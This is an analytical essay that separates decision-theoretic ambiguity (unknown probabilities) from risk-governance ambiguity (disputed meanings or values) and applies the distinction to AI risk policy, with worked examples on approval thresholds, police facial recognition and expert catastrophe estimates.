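# Ambiguity in Decision Theory and in Risk Governance: Telling Them Apart in AI Risk Policy

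## Two meanings of ambiguity and the responses they call for

Ambiguity has different technical meanings in decision theory and risk governance. Decision theory studies how a person or an organisation should choose among options when the results are uncertain. Decision theorists call a choice ambiguous when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown or known only imprecisely. Risk governance studies how governments, companies and the public handle risks together. Scholars in that field call a risk ambiguous when people accept the same findings but disagree about what the findings mean or how much danger is tolerable. Arguments over AI risk draw on both fields, so "the risk is highly ambiguous" can mean that evidence is scarce or that people's values conflict.

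We call the decision theorist's sense of ambiguity "probability ambiguity" and the risk governance sense "governance ambiguity". A single risk can have both, but they need different remedies. More evidence, or caution while the evidence is missing, can address probability ambiguity. It does little for governance ambiguity, where the usual advice is deliberation, meaning an organised exchange of reasons among experts, affected groups or citizens.

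### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The decision theorist's sense goes back to two books of 1921. In one of them, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that if entrepreneurs knew the odds of every possible result, they could treat losses over many ventures as a fixed cost, and competition would leave no profit. So profit must come from situations where nobody can work out the odds. Anyone can calculate the odds for a die from the equal chances of its faces, and an insurer can work out the odds of a house fire by counting past fires in similar buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no group of similar cases to count, and can only form an estimate. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty". Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty"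 for a situation in which one can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

The other book was *A Treatise on Probability* by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. A coin tossed ten thousand times and a coin never tossed may both get a probability of one half for heads, but the first figure has much more weight. Keynes also explored whether a theory of probability could use imprecise values, and Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, name several mathematicians and statisticians who continued that work. Keynes's ideas only partly resemble the later theory of ambiguity. Dow (2016), in *Uncertainty*, treats ambiguity as a measurable degree of incompleteness in what someone knows, and Keynesian uncertainty as something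 nobody can eliminate even in principle.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have made the distinction unnecessary. The standard way to value an option is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility (a number for how good it is to the chooser) multiplied by its probability, or Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ)*p*(*E*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the outcome if event *E*ᵢ happens. An option with a 30 per cent chance of something worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, scores 3. The formula needs probabilities, and Savage showed how to obtain them without any statistics. As Moscati and Zappia explain, he proved that if a person's choices obey a short list of consistency rules, there is exactly one set of probabilities with which that person acts as though maximising expected utility. These probabilities can be inferred from the choices. For example, someone who would rather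 stake a prize on rain than on sunshine thinks rain more likely. Savage put the rules forward as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow, whether or not people always do, and anyone who follows them treats every uncertainty as a risk.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg doubted that this always works. In his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other also holds only red and black balls, but the reader doesn't know how many of each, and the number of red balls could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing.

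People are typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within either urn. But when asked which urn they would rather bet on, most people choose the known urn for red and again for black. Let *p* be the probability such a person gives to red in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that *p* is below one half. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is below one half, so *p* is above one half. No probability, however subjective, can meet both conditions, so Savage's rules forbid this pattern of choices.

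Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He reported answers to hypothetical questions, gathered by his own account under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could cite an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with a similar result. Some people were indifferent between the urns, and a small minority preferred the unknown one. More tellingly, when Ellsberg showed people that they had broken the rules, some regretted their choices, but others, including Savage, thought it over and kept them. Since Savage had written the rules himself, it is hard to call the preference a mistake without further argument. Decision theorists now call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

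The prizes are the same for both urns, and people who are indifferent between red and black in each urn do not seem to think either colour is likelier. Ellsberg concluded that the quality of the information about the odds was a third factor in the choice. He called this factor ambiguity and said it depended on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information", which together determine how much confidence a person has in an estimate. One way to picture ambiguity is as the set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. For red, this set contains only one half in the known urn but runs from 0 to 1 in the unknown urn.

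Ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense comes in degrees, whereas Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on whether anyone can measure the probability. Summaries tend to exaggerate this difference. Knight admitted "all gradations" between a perfectly uniform group of cases and a unique one, and in a passage that Ellsberg quotes, he noticed that people judge the value of an estimate separately from making it. If people draw two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, their reluctance to bet on it decreases somewhat but does not disappear. Many will stay with the known urn even if its mix worsens to 49 winning balls against 51, and then switch at some point as the odds get worse. Ambiguity can also be high where information is plentiful, if the information is unreliable or contradictory.

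Knight and Ellsberg disagreed about behaviour. Forty years before Ellsberg, Knight considered nearly the same urn and wrote that a man who did not know the mix "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". He added that when only a single case is at stake, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. Most of the people Ellsberg asked behaved as though it made a difference.

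"Unanimity" is the word in the definition most likely to mislead readers from risk governance. Ellsberg's outward signs of ambiguity include conflicting evidence and widely differing expectations among individuals. When experts disagree about how likely an event is, their disagreement is therefore a source of probability ambiguity. It concerns a matter of fact that better evidence could in principle settle.

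### The IRGC's vocabulary

The best-known statement of the second sense is in a white paper that Ortwin Renn wrote for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises governments and companies on risks that cross borders. The IRGC published it in 2005. *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008), a reprint of the main text, names three difficulties that risk assessors face: complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. All three describe the state of knowledge about a hazard, not the hazard itself.

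Complexity is the difficulty of tracing an observed effect to its causes when many causes interact, take a long time to work or affect people differently, as in a large chemical plant. Uncertainty is Renn's broadest category. It covers differences in how vulnerable people or ecosystems are, modelling errors (such as those from extrapolating animal tests to humans), random effects, and whatever the model leaves out. It also covers ignorance, the absence of knowledge. His examples include earthquakes, terrorism and the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species.

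Ambiguity may remain after a risk assessment is finished and nobody disputes its results. Renn defines it as "several meaningful and legitimate interpretations" of accepted findings, and divides it into two kinds. Interpretative ambiguity concerns what a finding means. If experiments show that activity in the human brain intensifies when people are exposed to electromagnetic radiation, two scientists can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the effect is an injury or a bodily response with no bearing on health. Normative ambiguity concerns what is tolerable, for whom and by what standard. For example, the statistics on bicycle helmets are straightforward and leave little room for dispute about what they mean, yet some countries pursue a paternalistic policy and others leave the choice to the cyclist.

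The helmet and urn examples show that neither kind of ambiguity implies the other. The odds in the helmet case are about as well known as they ever are in public policy, and people disagree about freedom. In the case of the unknown urn, everyone agrees that $100 is better than nothing, and only the odds are unknown. Renn expects a connection in practice, because high complexity and uncertainty make conflicting interpretations more likely, but he adds that simple and highly probable risks can also be controversial.

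In the white paper's ninth footnote, Renn acknowledges that other analysts use "ambiguity" for conflicting goals among the participants in a decision, or for the inability to estimate the probability of an event, which is probability ambiguity. He sets both meanings aside and uses the word for differences in interpretation and values among people who accept the same evidence.

The footnote cites a 2003 book chapter by Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, as an example of the probability sense, but the main text cites the same chapter in support of the opposite sense, divergent perspectives on a threat. Stirling's usage elsewhere that year fits only the main text. *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003), a discussion paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, sorts situations in a two-by-two grid by whether knowledge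 about likelihoods is problematic and whether knowledge about possibilities is. If only the likelihoods are problematic, the situation is one of uncertainty, as with many carcinogens. If only the possibilities are, it is one of ambiguity, as with the question of what counts as harm from a genetically modified crop. If both are, it is one of ignorance, and his examples include the hole in the ozone layer. Unknown probabilities are thus never "ambiguity" in this scheme, so the footnote is likely to mislead readers about how Stirling uses the word.

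Still, Stirling's ambiguity is wider than Renn's. Stirling illustrates it with 63 risk assessments of eight ways to generate electricity. The studies put a monetary value on damage to health and the environment. Their results for any one technology differ by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlap so much that even the ranking of the eight is unclear. He attributes this to different but equally reasonable assumptions about, for example, which effects to count and how heavily to weigh them. Here there is no accepted result for people to interpret, because the assessors made different judgements before they calculated anything.

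### Which response goes with which word

The table lines up the vocabularies. Its last column gives the response that the IRGC framework recommends.

| What is missing or in dispute | Decision theory | Renn | Stirling | IRGC response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | risk | simple risk | risk | routine regulation |
| The probabilities | ambiguity; Knightian uncertainty | uncertainty | uncertainty | precaution |
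| The list of outcomes | ignorance | uncertainty | ignorance | precaution, and resilience to surprises |
| What accepted findings mean, or what is tolerable | no special term; people assign different utilities | ambiguity | ambiguity | discourse |

The table has no row for complexity because decision theory has no term for it. For complex risks, Renn advises having experts pool and test what they know, and treating whatever they cannot resolve as uncertainty.

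What decision theorists call "ambiguity" is in the second row, which the IRGC labels "uncertainty." There the IRGC recommends precaution, meaning protective action before science has established the harm. In practice, Renn means moving in small steps, containing the hazardous activity, monitoring it closely, and above all avoiding anything irreversible. The IRGC uses "ambiguity" for the bottom row, where it recommends discourse. Risk managers are to bring in people who hold the conflicting views and let them question how the issue is framed, to reduce the dispute to a manageable number of options. Renn's example is genetically modified food, where even a good estimate of the health risk would not address the objections found in surveys. People objected to industrial agriculture and to tampering with nature, and doubted that rich countries with plenty of food needed the crops.

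The two responses overlap, since Renn recommends some form of discussion for every class of risk. The discussions differ in who takes part and what they cover. Under high uncertainty, Renn's *Inclusive Resilience* (2016) has stakeholders and public interest groups negotiate how much extra safety they want and what they will give up for it. Under high ambiguity, the wider public joins in, and the debate begins with whether the issue is about risk or about ways of living. Renn recommends this wider debate for any highly ambiguous risk, whether its uncertainty is high or low.

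Someone who takes the word in the wrong sense will therefore pick the wrong remedy. Suppose an evaluator tells a ministry that the risk of a new AI model helping someone build a biological weapon is "highly ambiguous", meaning that credible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 50 and the evidence does not favour any figure in between. An official who learned the word from the IRGC then convenes a citizens' panel. The panel may help judge which of those figures would be tolerable, but it cannot narrow the range. While it meets, the model may be on sale without the containment and monitoring that the IRGC's framework recommends for unknown odds.

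The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose everyone accepts a finding that regular users of an AI companion come to prefer its company to that of their friends, but people disagree over whether this is a harm, so an adviser calls the finding ambiguous. An official thinking of Ellsberg's urns takes this to mean that the estimates are uncertain and commissions a larger study. The study confirms the preference with a smaller margin of error, but people still disagree over whether it is a harm.

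### A third use: deep ambiguity

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the word in yet another sense in *Dark Speculation*. They write of "deep ambiguity" in the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, meaning that many of the possible harms have never happened and no analyst has thought of them. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and lacks only its probability at a given dose. For frontier AI, they argue, nobody can list all the harms that would need probabilities. They say explicitly that this goes beyond Knightian uncertainty.

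Deep ambiguity belongs in the third row of the table, with ignorance. Savage's theory is of little help there because it starts from a complete list of possible states of the world. Knight had glimpsed the problem in 1921, when he included among his factors in uncertainty events so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. Deep ambiguity has only the name in common with the other two uses. Governance ambiguity involves a dispute over the meaning of an accepted finding, while the unknown urn holds only red and black balls, so every possible draw can be listed.

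The remedies also differ. The IRGC responds to ignorance with precaution and resilience, while Carpenter and colleagues want to lengthen the list of described outcomes. They draw on an exercise in American terrorism insurance, where insurers must estimate their losses from events that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb scattering radioactive caesium in Atlanta and specifies the street corner, the wind speed and the direction of the plume. For AI, they propose that one group regularly write catastrophe scenarios in comparable detail and that a separate group of insurance underwriters repeatedly estimate their probabilities and losses. They do not claim that this would eliminate deep ambiguity, since some harms will stay unimagined. A scenario that reaches the underwriters moves up a row in the table, because its outcome now has a description and the remaining uncertainty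 is mostly about how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

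## How to tell which kind of ambiguity a dispute contains

People arguing about an AI risk rarely say whether they disagree about the odds or about what is at stake, and sometimes they do not know themselves. One way to find out is to write the decision down as a decision theorist would and see which part is missing or in dispute.

A decision in this form has options, the things the decision-maker can do, and states, the ways the world might turn out. Each option leads to some outcome in each state. Every state has a probability *p* and every outcome has a utility *u*, which together determine each option's expected utility.

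Probability ambiguity replaces a single probability, *p*, with a set of probabilities, so each option has a range of expected utilities. Governance ambiguity does not change *p*. When it is normative, the parties agree on what the outcome is but give it different utilities. When it is interpretative, they describe the outcome differently. In the dispute over AI companions, for example, one party might write "the user has lost interest in her friends" where another writes "the user has found company she likes better".

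Economists have modelled both conditions, but in a single person. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish "indecisiveness in beliefs", where a person has several probabilities and one utility function, from "indecisiveness in tastes", where she has one probability and several utility functions. In both cases, she prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of her probabilities or utility functions, and otherwise she cannot rank them. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty with indecisiveness in tastes*, gives axioms for a person who has several of each. The same mathematics describes a public dispute if each utility function belongs to a different party.

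### Four combinations

The probabilities can be known or unknown, and people can agree or disagree on the utilities, so there are four combinations. A company that uses AI to read and pay invoices faces neither kind of ambiguity, because it can count how often the software gets an amount wrong and everyone measures the loss in money.

Someone using an AI system to make a biological weapon is close to a pure case of probability ambiguity, because hardly anyone disputes that the outcome would be terrible. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists it among events whose probability nobody can measure because they have never happened or happen too rarely.

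British police forces' use of facial recognition is close to a pure case of governance ambiguity. The police compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the government, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches when the person is among the photographs. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects.

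Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher confidence threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained they were getting fewer leads, and that the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The police chiefs' documents acknowledged both the bias and the loss of leads. People disagreed about how many leads it was worth giving up to make the errors fairer.

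Software that scores job applicants' CVs can involve both kinds of ambiguity. Estimating the probability that it harms society more broadly would require tracing its effects far downstream, which Gasiola and colleagues describe as costly, especially for small companies. Part of the harm would also be to rights that have no agreed unit of measurement, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. In its impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

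### The same split for two different reasons

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve an AI system. Approval brings a guaranteed benefit of 1 and, with probability *p*, a loss of *L*. Refusal brings nothing. The expected utility of approving is 1 − *pL*, so the regulator should approve when *p* is below 1/*L*.

Two disputes could arise over such a system. In the unknown-odds dispute, everyone agrees that *L* is 20, but the evidence only narrows *p* to between 0.01 and 0.20. In the unequal-loss dispute, everyone agrees that *p* is 0.05, but one party puts *L* at 5 and the other at 100.

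| | Unknown odds | Unequal loss: relaxed party | Unequal loss: worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss *L* | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Probability *p* | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility of approving | 0.8 to −3 | 0.75 | −4 |
| Approve if *p* is below | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both disputes divide people between approval and refusal. When the odds are unknown, people who suspect *p* is near 0.01 want approval and people who suspect it is near 0.20 want refusal. When the losses are unequal, the relaxed party wants approval and the worried party refusal. Someone who hears only the conclusions cannot tell the disputes apart, because the conclusion depends on the product *pL*. A person who expects a loss of 4 may think that *p* is 0.20 and *L* is 20, or that *p* is 0.04 and *L* is 100.

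Learning the true value of *p* affects the two disputes differently. If a study finds that *p* is 0.03, the unknown-odds dispute ends, because 0.03 is below 0.05 and everyone now approves. In the unequal-loss dispute, the relaxed party's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the worried party's from 5 to 3, but neither changes sides. The study could have ended that dispute only by finding *p* below 0.01, where the worried party approves too, or above 0.20, where the relaxed party refuses too.

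When a dispute contains both kinds of ambiguity, research can be useless even though the probability is unknown. Suppose *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.20, and one party puts *L* at 5 while the other puts it at 100. The first would approve at any *p* below 0.20 and the second would refuse at any *p* above 0.01, so no finding inside the range would change either party's decision. A ministry told only that the probability is unknown might well pay for a study anyway. The study would be worth having if a third party who put *L* at 20 were deciding, because that party's threshold of 0.05 falls inside the range.

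### Three questions for the parties

The example suggests asking whether agreed frequencies would end the dispute. It is best to ask before the data come in, by having each party state the highest probability of harm at which they would approve. If the parties name similar thresholds, they disagree about the probability. If one says 1 in 5 and another says 1 in 100, they have different values or different ideas of the harm. Waiting to see whether new data end the argument is a poorer test, because a very high or very low probability can also end a dispute about values.

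Some people will not name any threshold. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act similarly, though implicitly, puts severity first. The Act prohibits the police, with some exceptions, from using real-time facial recognition in public places, and it bases this prohibition on how badly the practice interferes with people's rights, without weighing probabilities. No finding about *p* will persuade someone who takes that view of a system. Answers about thresholds are also hypothetical, and a company that wants approval has a reason to overstate how much risk it thinks reasonable, so it helps to ask about several systems and check whether the answers are consistent.

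It also helps to ask whether one person deciding alone would still face the difficulty. A lone regulator who does not know the odds is as stuck as a committee. In the experiment reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choices that could distinguish people who cannot rank their options from people who always can. They found evidence that some people cannot, because they have more than one probability in mind for an event. In the unequal-loss dispute, by contrast, a lone regulator who puts the loss at 5 approves.

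A lone regulator may herself be torn between 5 and 100, which Ok and colleagues call indecisiveness in tastes. So if she is still stuck when deciding alone, one has to go back to frequencies and ask whether knowing *p* would help her. If it would not, she has the same problem as the two parties, and she may need to hear from people who hold each view even though nobody opposes her.

The remaining question is whether the dispute would end if both sides agreed on a description of the harm. Sometimes an agreed description shows that they never disagreed. Suppose one assessor says that the probability of a chatbot causing harm is one in a million, and another says that harm is practically certain. The first means the chance of harm in a single conversation, and the second means the chance of at least one harmful conversation in a year. With ten million independent conversations a year, the yearly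 chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent, so the two estimates are consistent. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could choose whichever event makes its system look safer.

In other cases the parties disagree about the description. Suppose the people arguing over AI companions come to agree that a preference for the AI's company is a harm only if it leaves the user lonelier. If they then agree on what to do, the ambiguity was interpretative. If some of them still think that adults should be free to choose a lonelier life and others do not, it was at least partly normative. The agreed description may also replace the question of interpretation with one of probability, since nobody may yet know how often users become lonelier. Researchers could then try to measure this.

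### Why disagreement proves neither kind

The answers to these questions do not depend on how many people disagree or how strongly. People with identical values will disagree if they fill a gap in the evidence with different guesses. Ellsberg counted conflicting opinions among the signs of what this report calls probability ambiguity, and the widely differing odds that AI experts give for a catastrophe may be an example of it.

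Agreement does not rule out ambiguity either. Committee members can all agree that nobody knows the odds. They can also reach the same decision for incompatible reasons. Suppose one member thinks that *p* is 0.01 and *L* is 50, while another thinks that *p* is 0.10 and *L* is 5. Both expect a loss of 0.5 and vote to approve. If a study then shows that *p* is 0.10, the first member expects a loss of 5 and changes sides. The two members valued the loss differently all along, but nobody could see this from their votes. Finding governance ambiguity therefore requires asking what people would conclude from the same evidence, whether or not they currently disagree.

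### Johansen and Rausand's procedure

Engineers have a similar problem telling kinds of ambiguity apart when they assess the risk of major accidents. Johansen and Rausand criticise both established senses of the word in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014). They argue that Ellsberg's sense assumes a true probability that somebody could know, so it loses its meaning if a probability is only a person's judgement. They also argue that the IRGC's sense applies only to finished results, so it does not explain how ambiguity enters an assessment.

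Johansen and Rausand's objection to the IRGC is stronger than their objection to Ellsberg, since analysts make many contestable choices before they have any results. The objection to Ellsberg does not apply to every version of probability ambiguity, because a set of probabilities can represent one person's unsettled beliefs without assuming anything about a true value. Johansen and Rausand grant that definitions based on imprecise judgement are less controversial in this respect, but consider them too narrow because they leave out the consequences.

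They propose that ambiguity is the existence of several interpretations of the basis, content or implications of information about a risk. The interpretations may belong to several people or to one. They distinguish three kinds:

- Linguistic ambiguity is a statement that people can take in more than one way. One reading is what the speaker meant and the others are mistakes, as when a listener takes the chance of harm per conversation for the chance per year.
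- Contextual ambiguity comes from different premises or ways of framing the assessment, all of which may be legitimate. One evaluator may test an AI model with its safeguards on and another with them removed, and get very different probabilities of misuse.
- Normative ambiguity is the presence of conflicting values anywhere in the assessment, including the choice of what to measure. This is wider than the IRGC's normative ambiguity, which concerns what is tolerable.

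Careful definitions usually remove most linguistic ambiguity, which is neither probability ambiguity nor governance ambiguity. Contextual ambiguity is harder to classify. The two evaluators have estimated different things, the probability of misuse with safeguards and the probability without them, and both estimates may be precise. Which estimate matters depends partly on the factual question of how often people will manage to remove the safeguards, and partly on a judgement about whether the developer should be responsible for what happens when they do. Johansen and Rausand think contextual ambiguity can even be desirable, because it lets people see the decision from several sides.

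Their procedure has five steps, and the facial recognition dispute can serve to illustrate them.

1. *Find the ambiguities.* The assessor goes through the preparation, the analysis and the evaluation of the results, using checklists that the paper provides. In the police case one would notice the word "accurate", the question of whether to assess the software alone or together with the officers who check its suggestions, and the choice of threshold.
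2. *Sort them by kind and trace their sources.* "Accurate" is linguistic, because it can refer to finding the right person or to not suggesting the wrong one. Whether to include the officers is contextual. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigator look at every match, while a critic may care that the software puts some groups under suspicion more often in the first place. The choice of threshold is mainly normative. Tracing matters because people may present a conflict of values as an argument about the quality of the facts.
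3. *Treat each kind in its own way.* Assessors should specify what their statements mean, clarify the premises and remove discrepancies between them, and make value judgements explicit and consistent. Here they would report both error rates, assess the software with and without the officers, and state how many leads each threshold costs.
4. *Describe what is left.* The assessor says how the remaining ambiguity affects the answers to three questions: what can happen, how probable it is, and what the consequences are. The assessor also rates it as high, medium or low and names the main kind. The police case would probably rate as high and mainly normative.
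5. *Reconsider how to make the decision.* If the ambiguity is high and mainly linguistic, the analysts redo and rewrite the assessment together with decision-makers and stakeholders, and then the responsible official can decide. If it is mainly contextual, the official decides in discussion with stakeholders and experts, comparing alternative descriptions of the risk. If it is mainly normative, they should consider a deliberative decision, using the analysis to help people discuss what they would trade for what.

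The procedure does not adequately address probability ambiguity. The checklists include imprecise probabilities only as one way to present uncertainty, and the last step gives no advice about unknown odds. The police case also involves unknown odds. Wilding and Boffey report that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match, although by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The number of people questioned would have to come from records rather than deliberation. Someone using the procedure should therefore also ask, in the fourth step, which of the remaining disagreements a better count would resolve. Johansen and Rausand call their procedure "very coarse", and they did not test it on a real assessment.

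The procedure also takes the options as given, but a dispute about values can end when someone finds a better option, even if nobody changes their mind. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. If the new software also finds as many suspects as the old, the police and their critics no longer have to weigh leads against fairness.

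### Value choices inside a probability estimate

So far *p* has stood for facts and *u* for values. But people who estimate probabilities also make value choices, and philosophers of science have long debated whether they could avoid making them. If *p* and *u* cannot be separated, we cannot separate the two kinds of ambiguity either.

The EU AI Act, for example, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues found that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines gave a method for calculating it. When the data are thin, an assessor can use the upper confidence bound, roughly the highest probability that is plausible given the data, and probably overstate the risk. To avoid burdening companies with unnecessary rules, the assessor can instead use the lower bound and probably understate it. The choice depends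 on whether overstating or understating the risk seems worse.

In the approval example, three assessors could agree that the loss *L* is 20, which sets the threshold at 0.05, and still disagree about approval after seeing the same 50 independent trials without harm. The first uses the observed frequency, 0, and approves the system. The second began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, now estimates 1/52, or 1.9 per cent, and also approves. The third uses the upper 95 per cent bound, 5.8 per cent, and refuses, since with any higher *p* there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of 50 trials without harm.

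After 100 harmless trials, the upper bound falls to 3.0 per cent and all three approve. The choice of bound is therefore a value judgement that matters less as data accumulate. The gap between a party who puts the loss at 5 and one who puts it at 100 does not shrink in this way. That difference is the best reason to distinguish the two kinds of ambiguity, even though both involve values.

The defence is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold is one in a million, and bringing the upper bound below it would take about three million harmless trials. Nobody can run such trials for an event like an attack with a biological weapon. The choice of bound may then decide the matter for as long as the decision lasts, so an argument that looks technical is in practice about how cautious to be.

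Assessors can reduce the problem by reporting the whole range and leaving the choice of bound to someone accountable for it. Gasiola and colleagues similarly advise regulators to require estimates under several interpretations of probability. They worry about what they call "risk hacking", where companies that assess their own systems pick the interpretation that suits them. A company that equates probability with observed frequency has a reason to collect little data, because it can report a probability of zero if it observes no harm. Even when assessors report a range, someone still has to make value choices about which harms to test for, which trials resemble real use and when to stop testing.

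Estimates of a harm's severity also depend on facts. The worried party may put the loss at 100 because she thinks the system would injure twenty times as many people as the relaxed party expects. Evidence could settle that disagreement. The parties can check for it by dividing *L* into more specific outcomes, each with its own probability, until they agree on what each outcome would be like. If they still rank those outcomes differently, the remaining disagreement is about values. Even a disagreement about values sometimes ends with an official figure. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The award put a price on the violation for legal purposes, though others may still think the sum too high or too low.

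### What happens as the evidence comes in

Another difficulty is that one kind of ambiguity can replace the other over time. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), political scientists who study how issues reach the political agenda, argue that policymakers facing a new problem encounter "epistemic ambiguity", in which they know so little that they are unsure even which data to collect. As data arrive, this recedes and "interpretative ambiguity" replaces it. People then argue about what the data mean, how researchers gathered them and who should bear the costs, and better data can make the conflict worse. Both terms are broader than the ones used here, because epistemic ambiguity includes ignorance as well as unknown probabilities, and interpretative ambiguity includes conflicts of values and doubts about the data.

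Their illustration is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows why it rose, whether the change is permanent, or which neighbourhoods are in danger, and officials must choose what to measure. The first results point to one neighbourhood. Some people distrust the results because the findings conflict with their interests, while others argue over whether to build sea walls or restrict housing.

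The approval example can produce this pattern without anyone's values changing. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.50, and the relaxed party again puts the loss at 5 and the worried party at 100. Their thresholds, 0.20 and 0.01 respectively, both lie inside the range, so neither party knows whether to approve, and they agree to commission a study. The study puts *p* at 0.05. Now the relaxed party wants approval and the worried party wants refusal, so the city or ministry faces an open conflict. The governance ambiguity existed from the start, but it didn't affect what either party wanted to do until they knew the odds.

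This explains only part of what Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe. They also think that research creates new disagreements, because every study leaves something out and later findings reveal aspects of the problem nobody had considered. In the formal terms used here, such findings add new outcomes, which people may value differently. Their argument is largely theoretical, and they say it needs empirical testing. The police dispute fits it reasonably well. Measurements of the software's errors left less room to argue about whether it was biased, and the argument moved to how much bias to accept. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog, which are ways to manage such an argument rather than further measurements.

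The distinction is therefore more useful for analyzing the parts of a dispute than for labeling the whole, because most serious arguments about AI risk will contain both kinds of ambiguity, in proportions that change as evidence comes in. Asking the parties for their thresholds shows whether the next study could change anyone's decision. The question is worth repeating after each major finding, since a study may have settled the odds but raised a harm that nobody had put a value on.

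## Asking experts about AI catastrophe without mixing the two

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask experts for their judgement instead of counting past cases. The experts' estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Part of that range is probability ambiguity, and part arises because the experts were answering different questions. We can't tell from the estimates alone how much comes from each.

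In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) collects three recent estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, gave more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

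One person could hold all three views. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody regulates or slows AI, and that otherwise the next three years are safe. Her estimate of the risk for those years is then 0.1 × 0.70, or 7 per cent. If she adds 5 per cent for the rest of the decade and 38 per cent for all later years, she gets 12 per cent within a decade and 50 per cent overall.

Policy documents often list experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe side by side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. It also cites a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents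 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The list supports the proposal's claim that many experts take the danger seriously, but it does not show that they agree on a probability, because the estimates concern different outcomes under different conditions.

### The outcome, the date and the policy

In the newest large panel, estimates depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth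 of humanity within five years, the median by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Quoting the 62 and the 1 as two expert estimates of "AI disaster" would wrongly suggest a huge disagreement within the panel, because the two figures answer different questions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold between those two. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 participants counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. On average they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that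 level within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues point out that one tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths.

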